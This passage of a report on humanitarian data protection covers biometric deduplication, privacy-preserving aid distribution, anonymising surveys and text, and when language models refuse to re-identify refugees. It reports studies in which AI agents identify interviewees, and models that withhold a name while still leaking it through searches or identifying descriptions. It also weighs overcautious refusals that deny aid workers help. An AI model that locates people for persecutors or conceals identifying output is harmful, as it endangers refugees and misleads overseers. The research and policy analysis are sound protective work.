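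Whether one fingerprint is enough depends on the task. To confirm that the woman at the counter is Mara, software compares her print with one stored print. To confirm that she has never registered before, it must compare her print with everyone's, and each comparison could produce a false match. EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023), in *Janus*, calculate the result for 10,000 registered people. Suppose two strangers' prints match by mistake once in 10,000 comparisons, which is at the good end of the usual range. The chance that a newcomer matches somebody is then

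1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The software would wrongly flag most newcomers as duplicates. If it requires four fingers to match, the chance of wrongly flagging a newcomer falls to about 1 in 10,000, even with an error rate of 1% per finger, provided the errors are independent. The handbook's example therefore works for identification but not for finding duplicates in a large camp. An agency that wants to take fewer prints should first ask whether it needs biometrics to find duplicates.

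Some survey questions are easier to drop than others. In Halm's file, leaving out the district of origin cut the number of residents with a unique record from 28,700 to about 50. Planners need that column to plan for refugees' return but not for flour deliveries.

Deleting data limits what an intruder can find later. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which brings together UN agencies and other aid organisations, asks each organisation to set a schedule for destroying data and to keep sensitive data only as long as the data's purpose, the law or audit rules require (*Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action*, 2023). In 2020 WFP was actively managing only about a third of the identities in its SCOPE register. Deleting the rest would have cut the number of people exposed to a breach by about two-thirds. But auditors may want old records, and so may refugees, since a registration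 record can be a family's only proof of where it came from. An agency could give the family a signed copy before deleting its own, though a family on the move may lose it.

A deletion date also does nothing about copies the agency has forgotten, such as a partner's spreadsheet.

Field staff also need a plan in case their devices are seized. IASC describes an illustrative case in which an armed faction stops aid convoys and demands staff's devices and passwords. Ordinary encryption does not protect the data if soldiers can force a clerk to unlock the tablet. The tablet could instead encrypt each finished record so that only headquarters, and not the clerk, can decrypt it. But the clerk would then be unable to correct mistakes in finished records or look up a family while offline.

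### The Red Cross biometrics policy

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) restricts biometrics more tightly than UNHCR or WFP. Its biometrics policy (ICRC, 2019) allows them in aid distribution only if the data are stored on a card or similar device that the recipient keeps, with no copy in an ICRC database. If Mara had such a card, a scanner would compare her finger with the print stored on it. Anyone who seized the ICRC's office would find no prints from the distribution, and stealing Mara's card would expose only hers.

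Staff must first establish that they cannot achieve their purpose without biometrics. They may not make biometrics a condition of aid, and they must still serve anyone who objects. The ICRC also requires an assessment of whether it and its partners could resist a government's demand for the data. It will transfer biometrics to an authority only if all of these conditions hold:

- the transfer is in someone's vital interest;
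- the authority needs the data to meet a humanitarian obligation;
- the person knows about the transfer and does not object, except where the aim is to find a missing person or identify remains;
- an impact assessment finds no risk that outweighs the benefit;
- the recipient promises in writing to use the data only for that purpose.

Bangladesh's transfer of Rohingya data to Myanmar would probably have failed this test, because it is hard to see whose vital interest required it before the refugees had decided to return.

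The policy covers only biometrics, and a card cannot help an organisation find a missing person. The ICRC therefore still needs central records for tracing, and the 2022 cyber-attack exposed records of that kind.

Swissinfo's *Biometrics in humanitarian action* explains that keeping biometrics only on cards leaves the ICRC without a database for checking whether someone has enrolled twice. Someone who wants a second ration will not show the card from the first registration. In an article published by the AI Now Institute (2023), people who helped write the policy say it rules out central biometric databases "in the short term". The ICRC has since worked with computer scientists on two designs that would detect double claims without a readable central list.

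### Stopping a second collection

In *Not Yet Another Digital ID*, Wang, Lueks and colleagues (2023) start with a family that holds two cards so that one adult can collect the food if the other is ill. The distribution station has to detect whether both cards are used to claim the same month's ration, preferably without learning whose cards they are.

All of a family's cards contain the same secret number. On distribution day, the card feeds that number and the current month into a scrambling function:

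tag = F(household secret, month).

In March, Mara's card might produce the tag 7F3A, which the station stores. If her husband arrives later that month with the second card, it produces the same tag, and the station refuses the claim. In April, both cards might produce C19E. Without the secret, nobody can tell that 7F3A and C19E belong to the same family, so a stolen set of tags does not show who collected food or how regularly they came.

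Donors want proof that the food reached genuine recipients. To provide it, the card puts the ration size into a "commitment", a kind of sealed number, and signs it. Multiplying a commitment that contains 5 by one that contains 3 gives a commitment that contains 8, so the station can combine thousands of them and open only the total. An auditor compares that total with what left the warehouse, and never sees what any one family received.

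The design works offline, but it relies on nobody being able to read the data stored inside a card. Every smart card carries the same signing key, so someone who extracted it from one card could invent families and claim food for them. This fraud would be costly, but it would not reveal the real recipients.

The registration office is a more serious weakness. Its staff must see a family's details to decide what the family is entitled to, and the office keeps a list linking each household to a number used to cancel lost cards. An army that captured the office might still learn who had registered, though not when or where those people collected food.

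Donors may also resist this design. WFP's assurance standards require the agency to know who did and did not receive assistance in each cycle, but the design proves only that the total went to valid cards. Wang and colleagues think a proven total is enough in most cases. If WFP's donors disagreed, the agency would have to change its standards before adopting the design.

The first version also handles only fixed rations. *A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to a budget that people can spend with several vendors, which is closer to the cash aid in Dorra.

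### Stopping a second registration

Wang and colleagues assume that nobody has registered twice, which Janus is meant to check. In one version, Janus splits each fingerprint template into two pieces, neither of which reveals anything alone. For a tiny template such as 1011, the software picks a random string, say 0110, and compares the two digit by digit. It writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, which gives 1101. The registration station keeps 0110 and sends 1101 to a computer elsewhere in the organisation. It then deletes the original template and its own copy of 1101.

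When a newcomer scans her fingers, the two computers jointly compare her template with all the stored ones. Neither has access to the other's pieces, and the station receives only the result, which is whether she is registered. The computers can also refresh the pieces from time to time so that a set copied in January cannot be combined with one copied in June, but this does not protect against a thief who takes both sets at the same time.

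Even one bit can be dangerous, because soldiers who captured the station could press a villager's finger to the scanner to find out whether she had taken aid, much as the Taliban scanned the former commander. Every check needs the distant computer, so the organisation can shut off a captured station if someone raises the alarm before the soldiers start scanning.

EdalatNejad and colleagues built three versions and timed one check in each. The figures for the first two assume four fingerprints per person.

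| Version | People registered | Time per check | Data sent per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates split between two computers | 1,000 | 52 seconds | 2.4 gigabytes |
| Encrypted templates, with the key held elsewhere | 8,000 | 4.4 seconds | 155 megabytes |
| Templates inside a secure chip | 8,000 | Under 0.05 seconds | Under 1 kilobyte |

The researchers recommend the encrypted version for larger programmes. The chip is much faster, but other researchers have extracted secrets from such chips, and the data must stay safe for decades.

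Encryption puts a heavy load on the network. If traffic grows in proportion to the register, enrolling 8,000 people one after another would send about 600 gigabytes, which is more than many camps could manage. False matches also accumulate as the register grows. Registering all 40,000 residents of Halm means comparing about 800 million pairs of people. At one false match per 100 million pairs, which is the rate for four fingers, Janus would wrongly flag about eight people, so staff would need a way to hear appeals.

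The timings come from random data, not real fingerprints, and the researchers did not measure error rates. Refugees who have done years of heavy manual work may have worn prints on all their fingers, which would break the calculation's assumption that errors are independent. Janus also relies on the station to delete each scan after use. The ICRC is unusually well placed to run the two computers separately because it has offices in many countries and legal immunity from demands for its data, both of which a local NGO with a single office in the capital lacks.

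### Preparing a survey for release

Survey data is meant to be shared, so an agency cannot leave the answers on cards. When someone uploads a survey file to the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), HDX staff block downloads while they check for sensitive content. Pouye and Sahlu describe the next steps. Staff imagine how someone might try to identify respondents, select the quasi-identifiers and calculate the file's overall risk. If the risk is 3% or more, they discuss changes with the contributor. After making the changes, they calculate the risk again and measure how much information the file has lost.

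In 2019, the Centre for Humanitarian Data lowered its default threshold for acceptable re-identification risk from 5% to 3%. It sets the figure for each dataset with the organisation that supplied the data, and expects it to be lower in a war than after a natural disaster. Neither the 5% nor the 3% default seems to be based on evidence about how often people try to identify respondents.

Two common ways to lower the risk are coarsening, which replaces an answer with a broader category, and suppression, which blanks it. Mara's row might change like this:

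| Answer | Collected | Released | What a planner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 38 | 35–44 | Very little |
| Origin | Tesk district | Eastern Veldia | Where returning families would need help |
| Children's ages | 14, 7 and 3 | Three children, at least one under five | Who is due which vaccine |
| Grandmother's health | Can hardly walk | Blank | Evidence that the block needs home visits |

The official in Veldia could no longer match this row to Mara's entry in the civil registry, because many families would fit it. However, the people who might have sent a nurse also can't see the grandmother in the released file.

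Suppressing a small count in a table doesn't protect it if readers can calculate it from the other figures. If a camp reports 412 households and the visible blocks add up to 409, the blank block has three, so the publisher must also blank a second block or the total. UNHCR's *Organise Microdata for Social Scientist* gives an example of a simpler rule, which is to share no figures for an area with fewer than 1,000 refugees. That would protect a hamlet of 300 people, but it might also leave the hamlet off the map used to decide where to send water trucks.

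These methods mostly protect individuals. The Centre for Humanitarian Data also tries to keep data off the public part of HDX if it identifies groups and could endanger people, but finds such data harder to detect. A file could pass the 3% test and still show that one settlement speaks a minority language. A reviewer would recognise the danger only if they knew that people in that war are assumed to be on one side or the other because of the language they speak.

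When treatment would destroy too much of a file's value, the contributor can use HDX Connect to release the original only on request. IASC gives a similar example of a dashboard with a public layer and a sensitive layer for selected partners. Tiered access preserves the detail for planners, but they have to wait for approval, and small local organisations may not know whom to ask. Once a partner downloads the file, its safety depends on how secure that partner's laptop is.

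### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to published figures so that adding or removing any one household's data changes the chance of publishing any given result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller epsilon (ε) means more noise and stronger protection.

Suppose an agency publishes the number of households from Tesk in Block C. Adding or removing one household changes the count by one, so the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the standard deviation is 2 × √2, or about 2.8 households.

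The true count is 1, but the agency might publish 3 or −2. No published figure can change the odds that a particular household is there by more than a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. An official who thought it equally likely that the Orens were in Block C or not could become at most 62% sure that they were there. The noise also makes the subtraction that exposed a Tesk family earlier unreliable, because the noise in the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of 4.

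Now suppose a settlement has 700 households from Tesk, or about 4,000 people. The noise changes the count by six or less 95% of the time, so the agency will usually publish a figure between 694 and 706. A planner can use that figure to order flour. An army can also use it to find the settlement, because differential privacy only hides whether a particular household is in the data.

Publishing the count repeatedly weakens the protection. If the agency publishes the Block C count every week for a year with fresh noise, anyone can average the 52 figures. The average has a standard deviation of only 0.4, small enough to distinguish one household from none if the family has not moved. The agency therefore needs to set a total epsilon for the whole series, and either add more noise each week or publish less often.

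The amount of noise needed also depends on what the agency counts. If it counts people instead of households, a family of six changes the figure by six instead of one, so hiding that family takes six times as much noise. The noise affects figures for small groups most. An error of six hardly matters in a count of 700 households, but it makes a count of four malnourished children useless.

### Removing clues from text

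Adding noise or using broader categories does not help protect the interviewer's note about Mara's burned school and her brother's ambulance. The usual way to protect text is to mask the names of people, places and organisations. The note contains no such names, so masking software would leave it unchanged.

Wen and Li tested several treatments on the 143 AgentDoxx interviews they had also used to compare models. For each interview, at least one of twelve configurations had already identified the interviewee, so the results do not show the risk for all interviews, let alone for refugees.

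| Treatment | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and other entities masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Passages chosen by a trained model removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. For a persecutor who can run a dozen models, that figure is more relevant than the average of 62.0%. Masking failed because it left ordinary phrases in the text, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time.

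False details more than halved the average and defeated all twelve configurations in 44 of the interviews. Several models flagged the contradictions that the false details created but labelled them transcription errors. In humanitarian work, false details might lead a nutritionist to send help to the wrong village, and a court could not rely on altered testimony. Wen and Li warn that any defence that sends a searcher after an unrelated person only shifts the harm to that person.

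Removing well-chosen passages seems more promising. A small model, trained on records of how the AI agents had searched for people, picked the passages to remove. Removing them protected the interviewees about as well as false details did, without inventing anything, but took out far more text than masking. Nobody seems to have tested this on interviews with displaced people.

For most surveys, an agency can avoid the problem by leaving free text out of the released file. A staff member could instead read Mara's note and enter "former teacher" in the occupation field. Analysts would lose anything the interviewer heard that didn't fit the questionnaire's categories, which in a new crisis may be the most useful information.

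### Rules with weak enforcement

Humanitarian organisations already have rules for much of this. Marelli's chapter of the handbook requires an impact assessment before any use of biometrics, and treats passing aid data to police, security services or migration authorities as incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected. It also rejects sending recipients' biometrics to donors for cross-checking unless the recipients agreed to that use.

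IASC guidance covers data that can identify groups as well as personal data. IASC asks agencies in each crisis to keep a list of who manages which data, to agree on what is sensitive and how to share it, and to log incidents centrally. The Centre for Humanitarian Data reports that aid workers in 21 countries have adopted at least one of the recommended actions, most often a protocol for sharing information. Adopting one action is a low bar, and a signed protocol doesn't show whether agencies follow it.

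The guidance is also weakest where governments apply pressure. IASC says its principles are not "a compliance standard" and that legal obligations take precedence over them. The guidance excludes personnel data, so it does not cover staff lists such as those Israel demands.

In the illustrative case, the armed faction also demands monthly lists of everyone receiving aid. The agencies assess the impact, then decide to share personal data to keep access to the territory and protect their staff. They notify the people on the lists. Sharing the data may sometimes be the least bad choice, since refusing could leave the whole population without food. But the example shows that an agency can follow the recommended process and still give an armed group the names of aid recipients.

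Enforcement depends largely on who holds the data. An NGO may have to answer to a national regulator, but UN agencies and the ICRC have legal immunities and follow their own data protection policies. The ICRC lets people take complaints to an independent data protection commission. The Centre for Humanitarian Data describes OCHA's revised guidelines as a minimum standard, but only for OCHA. UNHCR fell short of its own policy when it assessed the risks of the Rohingya data transfer.

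Donors already require partners to use particular tracking systems, and could make funding conditional on deletion dates, an independent security test and a published summary of incidents. They would also have to stop asking for lists of names when a verified total would be enough.

### When withholding data does harm

IASC's version of "do no harm" covers omissions as well as actions. An agency that hides a clinic's location may protect it from shelling but may also keep an ambulance from finding it. The Centre for Humanitarian Data treats clinic locations as sensitive in a war but usually not after a natural disaster, so a flood in a war zone would be harder to classify.

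Organisations may already withhold too much. The Centre for Humanitarian Data found in 2019 research with its partners that organisations without help anonymising survey data often did not share it at all. Another agency may then repeat the interviews, which takes staff time and creates a second file to protect, or plan without the data.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data published McInerney's view that having the right data at the right time can be a matter of life and death. That is surely true of some data, since aid agencies cannot recognise a famine without household surveys. But there seems to be no documented case of withholding a particular dataset causing deaths, or of someone using public HDX files to find and kill people. Both kinds of harm would be hard to trace. For example, breach reports do not include children who die because a feeding programme went to the next district.

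Withholding data also affects users unequally. Veldia's army has a census, a civil registry and satellite images, so it loses little if an aid agency removes a population table from the web. A local charity with two staff members may have no other source. Withholding is more useful for details the army lacks, such as which block in Dorra the Orens moved to, and against armed groups that have no records of their own. An agency could therefore publish district totals that the likely persecutor already has, give block figures to vetted relief organisations, and restrict families' names to staff who need them to deliver aid.

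## What a model should refuse, and how well refusal works

Aid workers who need families' names also need software to sort them, and some will use a language model. The model can decide to carry out the request or to refuse all or part of it. This decision is hard to get right because exactly the same work can help someone reunite a family or hunt one down.

Suppose a user gives a model two files. One lists 60 people by name, age and home village. The other is the register for Dorra, the fictional camp where Mara Oren's family lives. The user asks which of the 60 are in the register, and in which block. A tracing officer might ask this to find parents who had lost a child on the road, and a ration manager might ask it to check for people already collecting food in another camp. An investigator documenting the burning of villages in Tesk might be looking for witnesses, and an officer in Veldia's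 army might be looking for dissidents. All four need the same join, and the columns don't show which of them is asking.

A model cannot rely on the user's explanation alone, because an army officer can claim to be a tracing officer. Li, who linked redacted interviews to scientists' publications, describes user intent as inherently unverifiable. A harmful request is even harder to recognise when someone splits it into harmless-looking parts. A model should therefore give most weight to facts that a liar cannot easily change, such as what the answer would contain.

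### Five criteria

A model should decide whether to refuse based on what its answer would contain, because users can lie about their purpose. If the model replies only that 41 of the 60 shelters are in Dorra, nobody can use that to find a particular one, but adding block numbers would let anyone do so. Leaving out names is not enough, because a map of the only settlement that speaks a minority language shows where everyone in it lives.

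The danger also depends on whom the people in the file fear. Giving a block number to a tracing service could have very different results from giving it to Veldia's army. The model will seldom have the full context, but a camp register lists people who fled something. Unless there is good reason to think otherwise, the model should act as if they do not want strangers to know where they sleep.

Evidence of a user's authority helps if it comes from something other than the user's own claim, such as an account that the developer has confirmed belongs to an aid agency. But the model also has to consider who else may receive the answer. Sarn's interior ministry could prove its identity and still pass the results to Veldia, as Bangladesh passed Rohingya names to Myanmar.

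A less detailed answer would serve many users just as well. A nutritionist comparing missed meals with missed vaccinations needs rates for each block, not a list of families. If a user insists on addresses when a count would be enough for the stated purpose, that is some evidence that the user has another purpose.

Finally, a mistake that gives an army someone's address can't be undone. An agency that wrongly stops a family's ration can at least restore it the following week, though the family goes hungry in the meantime.

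If an answer would locate people for someone likely to persecute them, the model should refuse regardless of the other criteria, including how good the requester's credentials are. Those criteria matter more when the danger is uncertain.

| Request about Dorra (invented) | Full help | Help at coarser detail | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verified tracing service wants to match parents with children who arrived alone | Possible matches, for a caseworker to check | – | – |
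| A ration manager wants to find families registered in two camps | Pairs of registration numbers, for staff to check | – | Cutting off families without a check |
| An investigator wants to document who burned villages in Tesk | Army units and commanders | Witness accounts by village and month | Witnesses' current addresses |
| A nutritionist wants to know whether children who miss meals also miss vaccinations | – | Rates by block, without small counts | Which household is which |
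| A man wants to find his wife in a leaked survey file | – | – | Her row, her block, and whether she is there at all |
| Sarn's interior ministry wants everyone who matches a list from Veldia | – | – | The whole request |

The model gives the tracing service full help, even though the answer names and locates children, because less specific information would not reunite them with their families. The matches go to a caseworker rather than straight to the parents, because the child may have run away from one of them. The caseworker can then speak to parent and child separately.

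The man looking for his wife may be desperately worried, or he may be the reason she left. In the second case, confirming that she is in Dorra would put her in danger. The model can direct him to a tracing service, which can find her and ask whether she wants contact. That might delay him by several weeks, a real hardship if he is honest, but confirming where she is could get her killed.

Someone's fear of being identified is not enough reason for a model to refuse the investigator's request. A commander who burned a village may fear prosecution, but that is no reason to protect him. A court has to show him the evidence and let him respond, which gives it a chance to correct a wrong match. If the investigator planned to post the names online instead, the model should be much more reluctant to help, because a false match could get an innocent person killed.

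Of the refused requests, the one from Sarn's ministry has the strongest justification. A state may legitimately look for violent criminals among the people it shelters. But it can do so by presenting evidence about a particular suspect, without checking everyone in a camp against a list drawn up by the army they fled. Replacing names with registration numbers would not protect the residents, because the ministry could look the numbers up.

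### What developers' policies forbid

Developers set out what users may not do with their models in usage policies. These differ from refusals because a user can break a policy without the model detecting it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect in its current form on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years old and much shorter.

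| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking people | Banned without consent, even through data collected earlier | Banned if it uses private information without authorisation | Banned without consent |
| Naming anonymous people | Banned if the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm | General privacy rule only | General privacy rule only |
| Inferring sensitive traits | Banned if based on biometric data | Banned | General privacy rule only |
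| Decisions about migrants | A qualified person must review them | A human must review them | Harmful automated decisions in high-risk areas need human supervision |
| Exceptions | Tailored contracts for some governments | Approved partners, case by case | Substantial public benefit, among others |

All three developers' policies would forbid the army officer's search, but they are less clear about the tracing officer's. Anthropic bans tracking people without their consent, including by analyzing data collected earlier, and a lost child cannot consent. But a single comparison of two lists may not count as the "monitoring" the rule describes, and parents who registered with the service have agreed to their side of the match. Google's exception for public benefit would probably allow the tracing officer's search. It would be simpler for all three developers to name family tracing as a permitted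 use.

War crimes investigators face a similar difficulty. Anthropic lets courts and law enforcement agencies use its models for legal research and analysis, but forbids using them to suggest whom to investigate, charge or arrest. These rules seem to allow a charity to list the units present when a village burned, but they probably don't allow a prosecutor to ask which commander to charge. OpenAI would require the prosecutor to get approval first.

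Anthropic's rule against naming anonymous people depends on the user's aim, so it does not cover the nutritionist whose agent names a household by accident. Its rule on inferring religion or politics applies only to biometric data, so it would not cover a guess based on surnames or on when someone withdraws cash. OpenAI's wording would cover both. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* narrows the gap by also barring agents from compiling profiles based on protected attributes.

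Anthropic exempts aggregated and anonymised analysis from its surveillance rules, unless the user intends it for a purpose those rules forbid. Without that condition, the exemption would have allowed a model to draw the 1942 block maps of Japanese Americans, which were aggregate data.

Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a model's recommendation before anyone loses a government benefit or essential service, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Wholly favourable recommendations do not need the review. If the rule also applies to an aid agency's rations, the manager in Dorra could let a model approve families without review, but not remove them. This fits the criterion about undoing harm, since mistakenly leaving children without food is harder to undo than wasting some flour.

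Some terms of use also apply to models that people download. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* forbids tracking people without consent and generating identifying information to cause harm. It also covers modified versions of the models. But Google cannot detect a breach by watching what a model does on someone else's computer.

### Different terms for governments

Governments are the most likely customers for a system that finds people, and they can negotiate their own terms. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI approves national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses case by case. The public sees these contracts only in part, if at all.

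Negotiations between Anthropic and the US Defense Department broke down publicly in early 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for the department. It still barred the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on 26 February.

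The Intercept (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then began removing it from its systems.

Judges have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in a related case, finding that it wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the supply-chain risk designation 2–1. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because, in her reading, the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement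 of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). If the September ruling stands, the department can treat a model's restrictions as a defect in the product, which gives other developers a commercial reason to remove theirs.

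Google accepted broader terms in its April 2026 agreement for classified work, which permits "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. The contract includes wording that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Read literally, this wording could allow mass surveillance with human oversight. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google must also adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If so, the model's refusals would not protect anyone from the government's use of it.

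Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised the contract for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google replied that it remains committed to the consensus against such uses without human oversight.

OpenAI took on the kind of contract that Anthropic had lost. OpenAI says the contract bars mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Critics told Fortune (2026) that it relies on existing laws and department policies, which the government could change. After protests, OpenAI added wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". EFF, an American digital rights group, criticised this wording.

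The larger gap for people whose records are in humanitarian data is geographical. Anthropic's disputed restriction on surveillance protected Americans, and the other two companies' restrictions cover domestic surveillance. None of these restrictions would stop the Defense Department from using a model to search for refugees in another country. The wording added to OpenAI's contract may not cover even some refugees in the United States, because American surveillance law generally uses "U.S. persons" to mean citizens and permanent residents. The refugees arrested in Minnesota had no green cards, though the Department of Homeland Security arrested them, not the military.

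OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* defines domestic surveillance more broadly, as a government's mass surveillance of anyone within its jurisdiction, which would include the refugees in Minnesota. Under this definition, Sarn could not use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Dorra, but the same surveillance by Veldia from across the border would not be domestic. OpenAI could still turn Veldia away because it prefers democratic partners and will not support genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. But someone at the company would have to decide that an army clearing villages was committing one of these crimes, probably while the army denied it.

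The same principles do not rule out military targeting, but they require closer scrutiny of systems that perform critical parts of it. They forbid a system that automatically determines that someone meets the legal standard for arrest. A map like ELITE, which officers use to choose whom to visit, might be acceptable if the officers exercise real judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that people may defer to a system's output, so a human signature alone should not be enough. But OpenAI accepts that it may see little of what its customers do in highly sensitive settings.

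### How often models refuse

In published tests, models without special instructions have rarely refused to identify people. In another part of their test with paired tables, Ko and colleagues asked agents outright to find the person who appeared in both tables, sometimes naming that person and sometimes not. Claude 4.5 refused 4 of 120 requests, GPT-5 refused 9 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini refused 6. When the user asked only for ordinary analysis, none refused.

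GPT-5 refused most often when the user named a person and the tables recorded places and times, in 5 of 20 cases. Ko and colleagues suggest this is because such a request looks more like tracking. If so, GPT-5 was responding to something close to the first criterion, which is whether the answer would locate someone.

The models were not always wrong to comply, because the researchers gave each user a plausible job and a reason to have both tables, such as checking whether anonymous reviewers had really bought a product. An aid agency looking for duplicate registrations would have a similar reason. The tests show that models seldom refuse just because a task involves identifying people, but they don't show how models would respond to Veldia's officer.

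### What privacy instructions change

An organisation that deploys a model can give it standing instructions to protect privacy. Wen and Li tested this on the 143 AgentDoxx interviews they had also used to test masking. Users still asked for a name, but Wen and Li used standing instructions to tell the models not to re-identify anyone. On average, the share of interviewees the models identified fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any treatment of the text itself produced.

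| Model | Can be downloaded? | Identified without instructions | Identified with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | No | 95.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 96.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 90.2% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | No | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 42.7% | 47.6% |

The models varied widely around the average. Two never gave the right name, while Llama 4 Maverick named someone, rightly or wrongly, in 139 of the 143 interviews. An agency that relies on such instructions should test the particular model it uses and retest it after an update.

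Across all twelve configurations, 727 of 1,716 responses still named a specific person. Only about 371 contained the right name, so roughly half of the 727 named only the wrong people, which the instructions also did not prevent.

Many models withheld a name they had already found. In 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the correct one had appeared in the search results. In one case, a model ran eight searches, put the interviewee's real name in two of them, retrieved eight pages that mentioned the person, and then returned an empty answer. The user may not have seen the name, but the search company received it, and anyone with access to the agent's log could read it.

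A response can also identify someone without naming them. Of the responses that withheld a name, 58% still described the person by details such as occupation and employer. One replaced the name with a notice that the identity was withheld, then described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, naming two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship. Anyone could type that description into a search engine. The equivalent in Dorra would be a model that declines to name the midwife but gives her home town, training college and year of arrival.

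GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0% for naming the interviewee in their final answers. However, Gemini retrieved the name in 62% of cases and described the identifying evidence in almost every response, while Terra retrieved the name in 18% of cases and returned nothing. An agency that counted only names in final answers would rate the two models as equally safe.

These results apply to an honest organisation that wants to restrain its own model. Whoever deploys a model writes its standing instructions, so Veldia's army would leave out any that restrain it. Such instructions help guard against accidents and against a staff member who asks for too much, but the results don't show what happens when the organisation deploying the model is hostile.

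Privacy instructions can also make a model worse at legitimate work. Ko and colleagues told agents not to link records across tables, to refuse requests to identify a specific person, and to offer aggregate analysis instead. When users named someone to find, Claude 4.5's rate of successful links fell from 98% to 3%, but the share of the task it completed also fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's rate of successful links fell from 85% to 2%, while the share of the task it completed fell only from 87% to 82%.

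Some loss was unavoidable because the instructions forbade part of what the user wanted, but GPT-5's result suggests that most of Claude's loss was avoidable. For ordinary analysis, Claude's completion rate fell much less, from 97% to 92%, but GPT-5's fell more, from 87% to 77%. Newer models may handle the distinction better.

The wording would also have to depend on the aid worker's job. An instruction never to link records would suit the nutritionist, but it would forbid the tracing officer's entire job. An agency could instead allow the tracing team's model to propose matches between parents and children, and tell it to leave out everyone else.

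Nobody seems to have measured how models respond to requests like the six about Dorra. Researchers could do this cheaply by giving models the same two invented lists, changing only the requester and the purpose, and counting how often each model helps, gives a less detailed answer or refuses. They should include languages that refugees and aid workers speak, because a model that refuses in English may not refuse in Tigrinya.

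### Models that anyone can download

Refusal may seem pointless if a persecutor can download a model and run it privately, especially since the best open-weight models did as well as any others in the full AgentDoxx test. Wen and Li warn that a developer's safeguards may not work when someone else runs the model. Kimi K3 seldom gave the right name under privacy instructions, but anyone who runs it can leave those instructions out.

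This objection is largely right in Veldia's case. The army has technicians and its own computers, and it may not need AI at all to work with tidy records. Refusals by hosted models, which run on a company's computers, might delay it by a few days.

Other people are easier to stop. The man with the leaked survey file probably uses whichever chatbot is on his phone. A militia may have nobody who can set up its own model, though it could rent access to an open-weight one from a company that does little to check its customers. The nutritionist isn't trying to identify anyone, so she has no reason to look for a model that will. A model that reports only block-level rates completely prevents the harm in her case.

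Refusals can therefore protect people from amateurs and accidents, but they cannot make a risky file safe to publish. An agency deciding whether to release survey data should assume someone will eventually give it to a model that refuses nothing.

### Refusals that hurt aid workers

Most of the people a cautious model refuses will be honest, because honest users outnumber hostile ones. Suppose 1,000 users ask a model to match people in humanitarian records, and ten are hostile while the rest are trying to help. If the model refuses 90% of the hostile requests and 10% of the others, it refuses nine hostile users and 99 honest ones, so about 92% of its refusals affect honest users.

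If a model refuses to help, an aid worker may have to compare the lists by hand, which is tolerable for 60 names but not for 6,000. A lost child might wait months longer for a match. The worker might also paste the register into a service with weaker safeguards, and then the refusal would have made the data less safe.

Coarser answers would reduce this harm. If two-thirds of the 99 honest users needed only counts or rates, the model could give them those, and only 33 would go without the help they needed. Verification could reduce that number further. Anthropic already lets some users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, and a developer could offer something similar to tracing services and aid agencies. A large organisation would pass such a check easily, but a two-person local charity might need an established aid organisation to vouch for it.

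Verification creates a risk, because an armed group that seized a verified agency's laptop would gain the agency's privileges. Verification is still better than asking a model to judge from a few sentences whether a user is honest.

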